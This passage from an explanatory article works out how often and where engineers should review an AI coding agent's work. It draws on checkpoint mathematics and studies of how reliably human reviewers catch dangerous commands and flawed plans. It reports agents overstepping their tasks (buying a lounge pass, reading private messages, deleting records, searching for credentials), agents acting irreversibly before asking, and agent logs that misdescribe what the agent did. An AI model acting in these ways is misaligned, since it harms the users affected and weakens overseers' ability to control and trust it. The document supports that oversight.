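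Doubt during the work was no more useful. Confidence fell over the run in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but by nearly the same amount whether the attempt later succeeded or failed. Telling the second agent to hunt for bugs helped somewhat, cutting the share of failures it rated highly from 72% to 45%. It also seemed to make Gemini's and Claude's ratings better at separating successes from failures, though with 100 tasks this could be chance.

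An agent may also misuse an accurate estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, on tasks such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Two of the models leaned towards acting once accuracy passed roughly 54%, while four others still preferred to hand over the decision at 90%. Through training, one small model learned to calculate the expected costs and then made almost every decision correctly, but its accuracy fell to about 84% when the researchers withheld the estimate and it had to produce its own. These were single decisions rather than day-long coding jobs, but they suggest that comparing an estimate with τ is easier than producing the estimate. A line of code in the harness can do the comparison exactly.

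Agents could ask for help when they get stuck instead of giving a number, but models did this poorly in one benchmark. Trinh and colleagues tested four models on 150 coding tasks with three to five gaps in each. With complete information, the models solved 67% to 85% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing information, they solved 1% to 9%. Their questions covered 24% to 36% of the gaps, and many of the questions were irrelevant. The benchmark magnifies this weakness because an agent must fill every gap to pass and can't guess the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 later led the leaderboard on Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, at about 28% across coding and database tasks.

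Some agents notice the problem only after they have acted. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one where it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. In one failure, agents cancelled a flight before checking whether the traveller could rebook. The equivalent in the database move would be deleting the old records and then reporting that the new tables are incomplete. The harness therefore has to check whether a command can be undone before running it, without waiting for the agent to raise a concern.

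The results look better when agents must ask at a set time. Li and colleagues had nine recent models question a simulated client before writing any code, with instructions to clarify critical details. GPT-6 Astra then scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and 67% of its programs passed every test. The models and tasks differ from those in HiL-Bench, so the fixed timing may not explain the better results. But the result fits the case for a planned stop, which prompts the agent to ask even if it doesn't recognize that information is missing. A third of the programs still failed at least one test, so early questions can't replace a review of the finished code.

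Training may eventually make the estimates more useful. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent in a text-based game and cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. If that carries over to coding, such estimates would help a team more in choosing which jobs to watch than in deciding when to step in.

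For now, a team should let the agent's estimate add pauses but never remove them. The "or" in the rule already works this way, since high confidence doesn't cancel the pause before an irreversible action. Signs that the harness can observe are better triggers for the unexpected. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* lists several, including missing evidence, a failed check and repeated contradictory observations.

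### The reviewer's own work

Every pause also interrupts someone. Iqbal and Bailey (2008), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks*, tested software that delayed notifications until people reached a break in what they were doing. People were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications arrived immediately. An agent's milestones don't necessarily fall at such breaks. For example, the agent may finish its plan while the engineer is halfway through tracing a fault in another program.

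When a checkpoint blocks the agent, she can safely finish what she is doing before she reviews it. The agent sits idle while it waits, but that will often matter less than breaking her concentration. Delaying a non-blocking notice is riskier because the agent keeps building. She could let the schema message wait for a break in her work, but for no more than an hour. She can also time some milestones to suit her day, for example by starting the agent early enough that its plan is ready before lunch, or by scheduling the migration for an afternoon when she is free to watch it. If the agent starts searching for credentials, the alert should interrupt her at once.

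## How can the number and position of checkpoints be calculated?

Some stretches of work have few natural milestones. In the database move, the agent might rewrite 200 queries between the approved plan and the pull request. The engineer can use arithmetic to estimate how many queries the agent should rewrite before each review, and which points in the work are best to review.

### The square-root rule

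Suppose she checks the work after every k steps, and each check takes her a time c. Checking then costs c/k per step. If each step goes wrong with a small probability q, an interval of k steps contains an error with a probability of about kq. On average the error lies halfway through. She inspects about k/2 steps before she finds it, and the agent redoes the k/2 steps from there on. If r is the time to inspect one step plus the time to redo one, an error costs about kr/2. Multiplying that by kq and dividing by the k steps gives the expected cost of errors per step, so the total is

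cost per step ≈ c/k + qkr/2

Less frequent checks lower c/k but raise qkr/2. The total is smallest where the two are equal, at

k = √(2c / (qr))

Say a check takes 15 seconds, inspecting a step takes 10 seconds, redoing one takes 20 seconds, and 1% of steps go wrong. Then c = 15, r = 10 + 20 = 30, and the best interval is 10 steps.

| Check every | Checking, per step | Errors, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
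| 1 step | 15 s | 0.15 s | 15.15 s |
| 5 steps | 3 s | 0.75 s | 3.75 s |
| 10 steps | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 3 s |
| 20 steps | 0.75 s | 3 s | 3.75 s |

If a better agent cuts the error rate by three quarters, to 0.25%, the best interval only doubles, to 20 steps, so the engineer still has to do half as many checks as before.

The table also shows that the interval doesn't need to be very precise. An interval twice or half the best length adds only 25% to the cost. Because the best length depends on the square root of q, an estimate of q that is four times too high or too low makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two.

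The rule closely resembles one that computer operators have used for decades. Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) derives how often a long-running program should save its state so that a failure doesn't force it to start again from the beginning. The interval is the square root of 2 × (time to save) × (average time between failures). An agent with error rate q averages 1/q steps between errors, so the two formulas match. At a computer installation Young knew, a program failed about every 14.7 hours and saving took 15 seconds, which gave an interval of 21 minutes.

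Young assumed that operators notice a failure as soon as it happens, but an agent's misunderstanding can go unnoticed until somebody checks. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) reached Young's formula for late-discovered errors too, provided the delay is short compared with the time between errors. For a reviewer, how much good work she can keep matters more. If she throws away the whole interval instead of looking for the first error, she saves the inspection, but the agent redoes all k steps. The 2 then drops out of the formula, and in the example the best interval falls from 10 steps to about 9.

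### When the approximation fails

The derivation treats kq as the chance of an error, which works only while kq is small. A 15-second glance is realistic for one rewritten query but not for a serious review. If a check takes 15 minutes and nothing else changes, the formula gives an interval of 77 steps. For that interval kq is 77%, while the true chance of at least one error is about 54%. There may also be several errors, and the redone steps can fail again. According to *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017), Young's version requires the time between failures to be long compared with the time a save takes. An agent that needs 20 seconds per step and errs once in 100 steps makes a mistake about every 33 minutes, which isn't long compared with a 15-minute review.

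The formula also assumes that a check takes the same time however much work has piled up. In a real review, part of the time grows with the number of steps, and that part adds the same amount per step at any interval. Only the fixed part, such as opening the files and remembering the task, is a reason to wait. If 5 of the 15 seconds are fixed and the rest depends on the number of steps, the best interval is about 6 steps instead of 10. If there is no fixed part, waiting saves no time and she should check every step, as Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*.

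They also tested a version of the rule on GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers and got 4.9% of the steps wrong. After every k steps, a program checked the result, and the model redid the whole segment if it was wrong. The researchers set the cost of a check at 1, 4 or 16 times the cost of a model call. Of the intervals they tried, the ones with the lowest total cost were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted. Each fourfold increase in the cost of a check doubled the best interval, which fits the square root in the rule. This is good evidence for the mathematics, but the checks were done by software that never made a mistake, not by human reviewers.

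Zhao and colleagues also found that error rates varied sharply from one point in a chain to another. Checkpoints at fixed intervals therefore provide more review than easy stretches need and too little for hard ones.

*Cadence* (Wang, Ye et al., 2026) found a similar problem with coding agents. An agent working alone fixed 145 of 300 real bugs. In repeat runs, a second model inspected the work at fixed intervals and gave advice. The agent then fixed 23.9% of the 155 bugs it had previously failed to fix when the inspections came every 3 steps, but only 14.2% when they came every 15. On the other 145, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval tested. Infrequent checks are therefore enough for runs that are going well, but nobody can tell at the start which runs those will be.

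In an adaptive schedule, an automated monitor first inspects the agent's work after 5 steps. Each time it finds nothing serious, the interval grows by 2 steps, up to a maximum of 20. A serious problem resets it to 5. In a test of this schedule, a weaker agent fixed 42.3% of the bugs with 5.9 inspections per task, compared with 42.0% and 8.0 inspections when the monitor checked every 5 steps. The monitor also gave the agent advice, so the test doesn't show how well a human reviewer would do, but an engineer could easily use the same kind of schedule. For example, she could give the agent a larger batch of queries after two batches without mistakes, and return to small batches when she finds one.

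### Choosing positions by working backwards

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculated a position for each check instead of setting one fixed interval between checks. (The lead author, Jieyu Zhou, is not the Zhou who reviewed agent harnesses.) They first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven were dissatisfied with checking only at the end, which is how most such agents work.

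Participants tended to first confirm whether the result was what they wanted. If it wasn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning, corrected the first wrong step, and had the agent redo the work from there. They confirmed the result in all 40 runs, went on to diagnosis in 35, and to correction in 33. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's description of an action and what it did. In one case the log entry was "click July 4th" but the screenshot showed July 9th selected, which a reviewer reading only the log would miss.

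The model follows the same cycle. Each step has its own probability of success, and once a step goes wrong, everything after it counts as wrong too. T[i, j] is the expected time to finish the job if the user last verified the work at step i and will next check it at step j. V[i] is the lowest such time over all possible choices of j. Then T[i, j] is the sum of three parts:

- the time to confirm the state at step j
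- the probability that all steps up to j are right, times V[j]
- for each step m between i + 1 and j, the probability that the first error is at m, times (the time to diagnose steps i + 1 to m, correct step m and redo steps m to j, plus V[m − 1])

The last term is V[m − 1] because a user who finds the first error at step m knows only that the work is right through step m − 1. The redone steps could fail again, so they need another check.

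Every T depends on the best choices later in the job, so the calculation starts at the end. V is zero after a successful final check because no work remains. The method, called dynamic programming, finds the best choice from the second-to-last position, uses that to find the best choice from the position before it, and so on back to the start. The calculation can leave out the time spent correcting errors, because someone has to correct every error whichever schedule the agent follows.

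In the paper's five-step example of the method, steps 4 and 5 each succeed with probability 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

From step 4, the only option is to check at step 5. The user spends 1 unit on confirmation. With probability 0.15 the step is wrong, which costs 1 unit to diagnose and 1 to redo, and leaves the user back at step 4:

V[4] = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V[4]), so V[4] = 1.3 / 0.85 ≈ 1.53

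From step 3, the user could wait until step 5. If step 4 was wrong (probability 0.15), she diagnoses one step, the agent redoes two, and she is back at step 3. If step 5 was the first error (probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275), she diagnoses two steps, the agent redoes one, and she is back at step 4:

T[3, 5] = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + V[3]) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53)

If this is the better option, V[3] equals T[3, 5], and the equation gives about 2.39. The alternative is to check at step 4 first:

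T[3, 4] = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (2 + 2.39) ≈ 2.96

So the user should skip the check at step 4, because it would take a full unit every time but save work only when step 4 was wrong. With the other numbers unchanged, the check would be worth doing if a confirmation took less than about a third of a unit.

Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing job with different success rates for the steps. When steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. At 99%, it had only one check, at the end. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around them.

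Placement mattered less when all the steps were alike. The researchers also simulated schedules with checks at random positions, running each 5,000 times. The calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best of these, because a random schedule with about the right number of checks came close. For a run of similar queries, the square-root rule is therefore enough. The backward calculation is more useful when the engineer knows that some steps are harder, such as queries that join several tables.

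### A test with people

Forty-eight people then tried the schedule while watching a simulated agent fill a shopping cart, edit an image and play Overcooked, a cooking video game. The researchers used a simulation so they could fix the agent's speed and choose where it made errors. They copied errors that real agents make, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item. For each kind of task, every participant supervised one run with the calculated checks and one with a single check at the end. The error was in the same place in both runs.

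Runs took an average of 264.7 seconds with only a final check and 228.9 seconds with the calculated checks, a reduction of 13.54%. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for Overcooked and 7.5% for image editing.

The extra checks helped most with early errors, cutting the total time by about 29%. They saved only about 2% for errors in the middle of a run and added 4.5% for late ones. This makes sense because a late error leaves little work to redo and the final check would have revealed it soon anyway. The results also support the case for reviewing a plan.

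With the calculated checks, participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. However, they sometimes misjudged the need for checks. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, but agents often failed at it.

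The time saved in ordinary use would probably be smaller. Each participant did six runs with a planted error and one without, but the average seems to come only from the 144 pairs of runs with errors. At the accuracies the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would have had no error, and in those runs extra checks only add time.

The average also includes the time participants spent waiting while the agent worked, which made up 78% of the total. An engineer supervising a day-long migration would do other work while the agent ran. A minute of the agent's rework would matter less to her than a minute of her own reviewing, and each check would interrupt her. If she counts only her own time, r shrinks, c grows, and the best interval is longer than the model's estimate. If the release is urgent, the agent's time counts in full.

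The accuracies are out of date. Zhou and colleagues assumed that 87.5% to 93% of steps succeed, which matches benchmarks where models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 often completed only 30% to 60% of tasks. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, so checks have less to find. In the *Cadence* experiments, monitoring raised the success rate from 17.0% to 42.3% for an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 48.3% to 53.0% for one built on the stronger GPT-5-mini. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the stronger agent finishing in fewer steps, which meant it was inspected fewer times. A team should therefore use error rates from its own agent on its own work, and measure them again when the model changes.

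### What if the reviewer misses the error?

Both the square-root rule and the backward calculation assume that a reviewer who looks at wrong work always notices the error. The small study before the experiment cast doubt on this, because participants failed to identify an error in 5 of its 40 runs. Two of these runs involved hotel bookings where it wasn't clear what counted as wrong. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants saw that the result was odd but couldn't find the step that caused it.

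A simple condition brings the catch rate into the calculation. Let P be the chance that something is wrong at the checkpoint, d the catch rate, and L the loss that the reviewer averts by catching the error now instead of later. The checkpoint pays only if

P × d × L > c

In this example with invented numbers, a plan has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that would take 10 hours to fix later, and reading the plan takes 10 minutes. A perfect reviewer would save an average of 30 minutes per plan. With a catch rate of d = 0.8, the average saving is 24 minutes, well above the 10 minutes spent reading. With d = 0.136, a figure explained in the next section, the saving is about 4 minutes, so the review takes more time than it saves. The review breaks even at a catch rate of one third.

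Under this condition, a team can make a poor checkpoint worthwhile in three ways. It can move the checkpoint to riskier work, where P is higher, help the reviewer catch more, perhaps by showing her the test results and how the work differs from the plan, or check earlier, where L is larger because less work depends on the mistake. Making the review faster helps only if d doesn't fall by as much as c.

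How often a reviewer rejects good work matters too. If she stops 13.6% of the wrong changes and also 13.6% of the right ones, the changes she approves are as likely to be wrong as they were before her review. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in general, an extra check lowers the odds that accepted work is wrong only if it rejects wrong work more often than right work.

A low catch rate also distorts the estimates used to set the schedule. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating each step's success probability from the successes and failures counted as the agent works, but this count includes only the failures that somebody noticed. Suppose the true error rate is 1%, reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, and the rest are never found. The agent's apparent error rate is then 0.136%. In the earlier example, the square-root rule would have the team check every 27 steps instead of every 10, because its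 reviewers missed most of the errors. To correct for this, the team could have someone re-examine a random sample of approved work more carefully and estimate q from that sample.

Missed errors also stay in the work until a later check, so each one takes more effort to fix. More frequent checks should help, but only if reviewers, who have limited time and attention, stay just as careful when they have more reviews to do.

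### Irreversible steps need their own stop

The calculations assume that the agent can fix every error by redoing work, but it can't take back duplicate alerts or restore lost records.

To include such harm by making L very large, the engineer would have to express a customer's lost opt-out in minutes of her own time and multiply it by a probability she can't estimate well. After 50 clean runs, she can't tell an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, yet when losses are large, that difference could decide whether the schedule includes the checkpoint at all.

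The timing is also wrong, because both methods put the check after the steps have run so that the user can look at the result. Even a check after every step would show the engineer the production migration only once the records had moved, but she needs to see the command before it runs.

The more accurate the agent, the more likely the formula is to place a checkpoint too late to stop an irreversible step. In the simulations, an agent with 99% accuracy per step got only one check, at the end of the job, which is too late if the job ends with a migration. A checkpoint before an irreversible step should therefore be mandatory, whatever interval the formula gives. Zhou and colleagues leave such steps out of their model, but they suggest that future work study mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of estimated accuracy.

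### From an interval to a milestone

A calculated interval can end partway through a change. After 10 steps, for example, the agent may have changed half of a file, leaving the old and new versions of a query side by side. The reviewer would have to work out which gaps are just unfinished work. If she waits until the file is finished, she can judge it as a whole and run its tests.

Waiting for a complete file adds little to the cost per step, which changes slowly near the best interval. In the earlier example, checking after 13 steps instead of 10 adds less than 4%. That is easily worth it if a complete file takes even a few seconds less to review than a partial one.

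Young expected the same adjustment for saved states. He wrote that when a program can save only at the end of a job step, the calculated interval is a "design goal" that it won't always meet exactly. *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem*, a 1983 manuscript by Toueg and Babaoğlu, doesn't require even intervals. It divides a program into tasks, allows saving only between tasks, and lets the time needed to save differ from one boundary to another. Its method works through the tasks in order to find the boundaries that give the shortest expected running time. A team could use the same approach for reviews by listing its milestones, estimating how long each would take to review, and choosing checkpoints only from that list.

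Some evidence suggests that milestones also work better than even spacing for agents. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate software by clicking and typing. A small model did the work, and a stronger one checked it whenever a classifier detected a milestone. A second classifier handed control to the stronger model when the agent seemed stuck. The paper compares this system with checks every 3, 5 or 7 steps and reports the best of the three. On desktop tasks, the system succeeded 58.2% of the time at $0.05 per task, against 55.1% at $0.07 for even spacing. On web tasks, it succeeded 58.8% of the time against 52.5%, also at a lower cost.

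Wei and colleagues attribute the larger gap on web tasks to the tasks' length. A typical one takes about 10 steps, so an evenly spaced check can easily come before there is anything to judge or after the agent has gone astray. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of milestones, because the event-based system also had the detector for stuck agents. The reviewer was also a model rather than a person. The classifier found about 65% of the milestones that a stronger model had labelled, and about 41% of its detections were wrong. These errors matter less in software development, where other programs can report many of the milestones.

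In the database move, the engineer could start with the mandatory stop before the production migration and the reviews of the plan and the pull request, then compare the gaps between them with the calculated interval. If the interval is about 70 steps and the agent takes about 150 to rewrite the queries, one extra check is enough, when the agent finishes the file closest to the halfway point, while a 40-step job wouldn't need the extra check.

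## How often do reviewers catch something wrong?

The 13.6% catch rate in the plan-review example comes from a test of how people review single commands, which are much smaller than a plan. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the experiment, which compared the automated check with people who approve each command themselves. Anthropic ran the comparison before it made auto mode the default in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor's system replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so an approval never ran anything dangerous.

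The testers refused 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a team already has such a check, also prompting people about every command adds little. The check and the testers together stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is 6 more than the check stopped alone (89.0%). If one prompt in 1,000 were for a dangerous command, which is an invented rate, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one command that the check had missed.

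The testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed. They refused only 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If the mistakes had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Some dangerous commands were probably harder for both the testers and the check to detect. A team therefore can't multiply the separate miss rates of a person and a check to work out how often both will miss a dangerous command.

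The table is more worrying if the check escalates every suspicious command to a person for a final decision. If that person decided as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 commands (85%) that the check had correctly flagged. The testers didn't know which commands the check had flagged, and someone who did would presumably look harder. But auto mode falls back on asking the user after repeated refusals, so how people respond to flagged commands matters.

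### Limits of the tester study

How well the study represents real work is a bigger concern than chance, because with 1,053 testers the margin of error is only about two percentage points. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the result as an argument for the new default. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of different ones, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers and the check refused during the study, so a reviewer who refused everything would look perfect.

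The testers worked on unfamiliar code and had nothing of their own at stake. An engineer whose customers' records could disappear has more reason to read the prompt, and she knows which database is which. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study can't show whether, on balance, they caught more or fewer problems than engineers would on their own systems.

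Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible explanation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The decline also occurred within a single session, so it doesn't show how refusal rates change over weeks or months. Even so, the engineer has good reason to review the production migration before she has answered dozens of other prompts that day.

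Anthropic's data come from real sessions, where users had more at stake. From May to June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. So people working on their own projects also let serious harm through. However, these are shares of flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The figures also leave out harmful commands that users refused, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

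The most important limit here is that approving a single command differs from reviewing a milestone. A permission prompt interrupts other work with a line of text, while a plan review gives the engineer a complete document and some time to read it. The earlier example was therefore pessimistic in applying the 13.6% figure to a plan. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice fits the study if the review is a separate task with its own time, but less so if it is one more prompt.

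### Why a rejection rate isn't a catch rate

Users seem to treat plans differently from individual permission prompts. In Claude Code, they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts. (The 97% approval rate for prompts is a little higher than the 93% in Anthropic's earlier post.) Somebody who approves nearly everything may not be reading at all, whereas rejecting two plans in five usually means reading enough to object to something.

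But people can object to a plan that has nothing wrong with it. The engineer might want different table names, or she might have thought of a simpler approach while reading. She might also have changed her mind about the task. If P is the share of plans that contain a mistake, d is the catch rate and f is the share of sound plans that she rejects, then

rejection rate = P × d + (1 − P) × f

The rejection rate alone can't be used to work out how many plans contain mistakes, how many of those reviewers reject, and how many sound plans they reject. Suppose 20 of 100 plans contain a mistake and the engineer rejects 39. She might have rejected all 20 faulty plans and 19 sound ones, for a catch rate of 100%. If she rejected 8 faulty plans and 31 sound ones, her catch rate would be 40%, about what she would get by rejecting plans at random. She could also have rejected 39 sound plans and approved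 every faulty one, for a catch rate of 0%.

The 3% rejection rate for permission prompts is even less informative. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who catches every dangerous prompt would have a rejection rate only 0.1 percentage points higher than one who catches none. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the experiment is much stronger evidence for that than the approval rate is.

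The plan figure is still encouraging because it suggests that reviewers read the plans, which they must do to catch anything. But a reader can have strong opinions about a plan and still overlook what is missing from it. For example, the engineer might send the plan back twice over the order of the steps and never notice that it doesn't account for customers who have opted out of alerts.

### Approving, routing and writing rules in advance

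An experiment from the same month recorded both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Over one scripted day, the assistant sorted their e-mail, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, including buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

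One group approved or refused every action at run time. For a second group, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting 8 run automatically and sending 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

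| Arrangement | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at run time | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automatic routing | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

People who approved each action did much better than the testers in Anthropic's study. They also let through 94.1% of the necessary actions, and refused overreach about ten times as often as necessary actions. Overreach made up 39% of the actions the assistant attempted, but about 21% of those it carried out.

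Automatic routing didn't improve on this. The model had sent every overreaching action to a person, and people approved 142 of 308, or 46%. They had been told that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, and they had fewer prompts to review. The same arrangement looked weak in the two-by-two table, where people also approved much of what the model flagged.

The rules did worst, mainly because most of them left the decision to participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the 245 overreaching actions came back to them as ordinary prompts. They approved 133 of these and refused 66. "Never" rules stopped another 31 actions, bringing the total blocked to 97, and "allow" rules let the remaining 15 run. After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1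 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automatic routing, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Yan can't say why people in the rules group approved so many prompts. Some of the more cautious people had chosen "never" for certain actions, so they didn't get those prompts. But that can't be the whole explanation, because 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for spending money, and those 31 then approved the lounge pass 61% of the time, compared with 32% in the group without rules. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already taken precautions. People in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

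Yan later added participants to the rules group without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. But among the first 94 participants, whom the software had assigned at random, the rules group already blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved each action.

Some of the approvals also may not have been mistakes. An action counted as overreach if the tasks didn't require it, but some participants may have wanted it anyway. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight. Excluding that action raises the group's catch rate to about 68%. But preference doesn't explain all the approvals. Before the simulation, participants had said which kinds of action the assistant should never take on its own. Participants in the rules group approved 24 of the 56 prompts about actions they had put in that category.

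The difference between 59.6% and 13.6% probably has several causes. Yan's participants knew that their only job was to judge the assistant's actions, and they read plain descriptions of everyday actions instead of shell commands. They made at most 18 decisions in about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so they soon had reason to be suspicious. Each tester in Anthropic's study saw only one dangerous command among ordinary ones. An engineer supervising a competent agent is closer to the testers in that respect, since she may go for weeks without seeing anything she should refuse.

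For the database move, the results favour rules that settle a question in advance. A rule that the agent may never read customers' private messages gives the engineer one less decision to make, and the engineer loses nothing if the migration doesn't need those messages. In Yan's simulation, every attempt to read private information was overreach, yet only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for that category. "Ask" is the right setting for the production migration, but it only guarantees that someone gets a prompt.

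### Do people notice flaws in plausible plans?

Actions are easier to judge than plans, because a plan may look complete and still fail. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the actions as the agent carried them out, some could do both and some neither. For each task, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

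Three of the original plans had flaws and three were sound. The table covers the 127 participants who couldn't edit the plans and therefore all judged the same ones. Where the two groups differed, it gives both figures as a range. The last column shows how often the task succeeded when nobody intervened.

| Task | Original plan | People who distrusted it | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
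| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 11–20% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Alarm changes | Sound | 3–6% | 95% |
| Return flights | Sound | 13–16% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 6% |

On average, about 13% of these participants distrusted a flawed plan, and about 13% distrusted a sound one. If they had been reviewers, their rejections would not have lowered the share of flawed plans among those approved. According to He and colleagues, participants trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. The plans were well organised and covered most of what the user had asked for, and one participant wrote that there was nothing to improve.

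The average is a little unfair to the participants, because the flawed plan for the credit card payment still worked 78% of the time, so trusting it was often reasonable. The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust. The plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. A tutorial had explained this limit beforehand, yet at least 80% of the people in each group trusted the plan.

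Letting people edit the plans helped only a little and sometimes did harm. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. In the currency task, success rose from zero to only 10–13%. People also damaged plans that had been fine, and success in the alarm task fell from 89–95% without editing to 75–82% with it. A catch rate would miss this harm because it covers only faulty work. It is probably safer for the engineer to send a plan back with a comment, let the agent revise it, and then check the changes, especially if she doesn't know how the agent will interpret her wording.

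In the Japan trip, the plan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, so reviewing the plan couldn't reveal the error. When participants could correct the agent's actions along the way, success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. Most people still let the wrong itinerary through, even though they had the request to compare it with.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its success rates are outdated, and current agents would handle most of these tasks easily. The findings about human reviewers may be less outdated, because newer models make fewer mistakes but also write more convincing plans, and the remaining flaws are probably harder to see. The participants were online workers who had about half an hour for the study and earned a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. A database engineer would know far more about her own system than they knew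 about the agent's planning format, so their failure to spot a formatting problem is weak evidence about whether she would notice a missing table.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 214 people received AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers deliberately put one fault in each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, so the fault carried over into the text. Some participants first had to answer questions about the plan, such as what it assumed or what would happen if a key step failed.

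In the direct comparison, people's feedback was less accurate on tasks with a planted fault than on those without one. No question format reduced acceptance of faulty work by a statistically reliable amount compared with a plain "Proceed" button. The format that asked about assumptions did best in the direct comparison, but it was associated with lower accuracy than the button in a regression that adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Because these results conflict, the study isn't a sound basis for choosing a review form.

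Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people work through some of the tasks while thinking aloud. Only 4 read the plan first, while 5 went to the draft and 3 used the plan mainly as a reference. In the database move, the plan arrives before there is a finished product to skip to, which is a good argument for holding the agent until someone has read the plan.

In the earlier example, spending ten minutes reading a plan was worthwhile if the reviewer caught at least a third of the mistakes. Yan's participants caught more than a third on simple actions, while the people who judged the flawed plans in He's study caught less than a third. An engineer reading a plan for her own system could do better or worse than that threshold.

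### The missing experiment on pull requests

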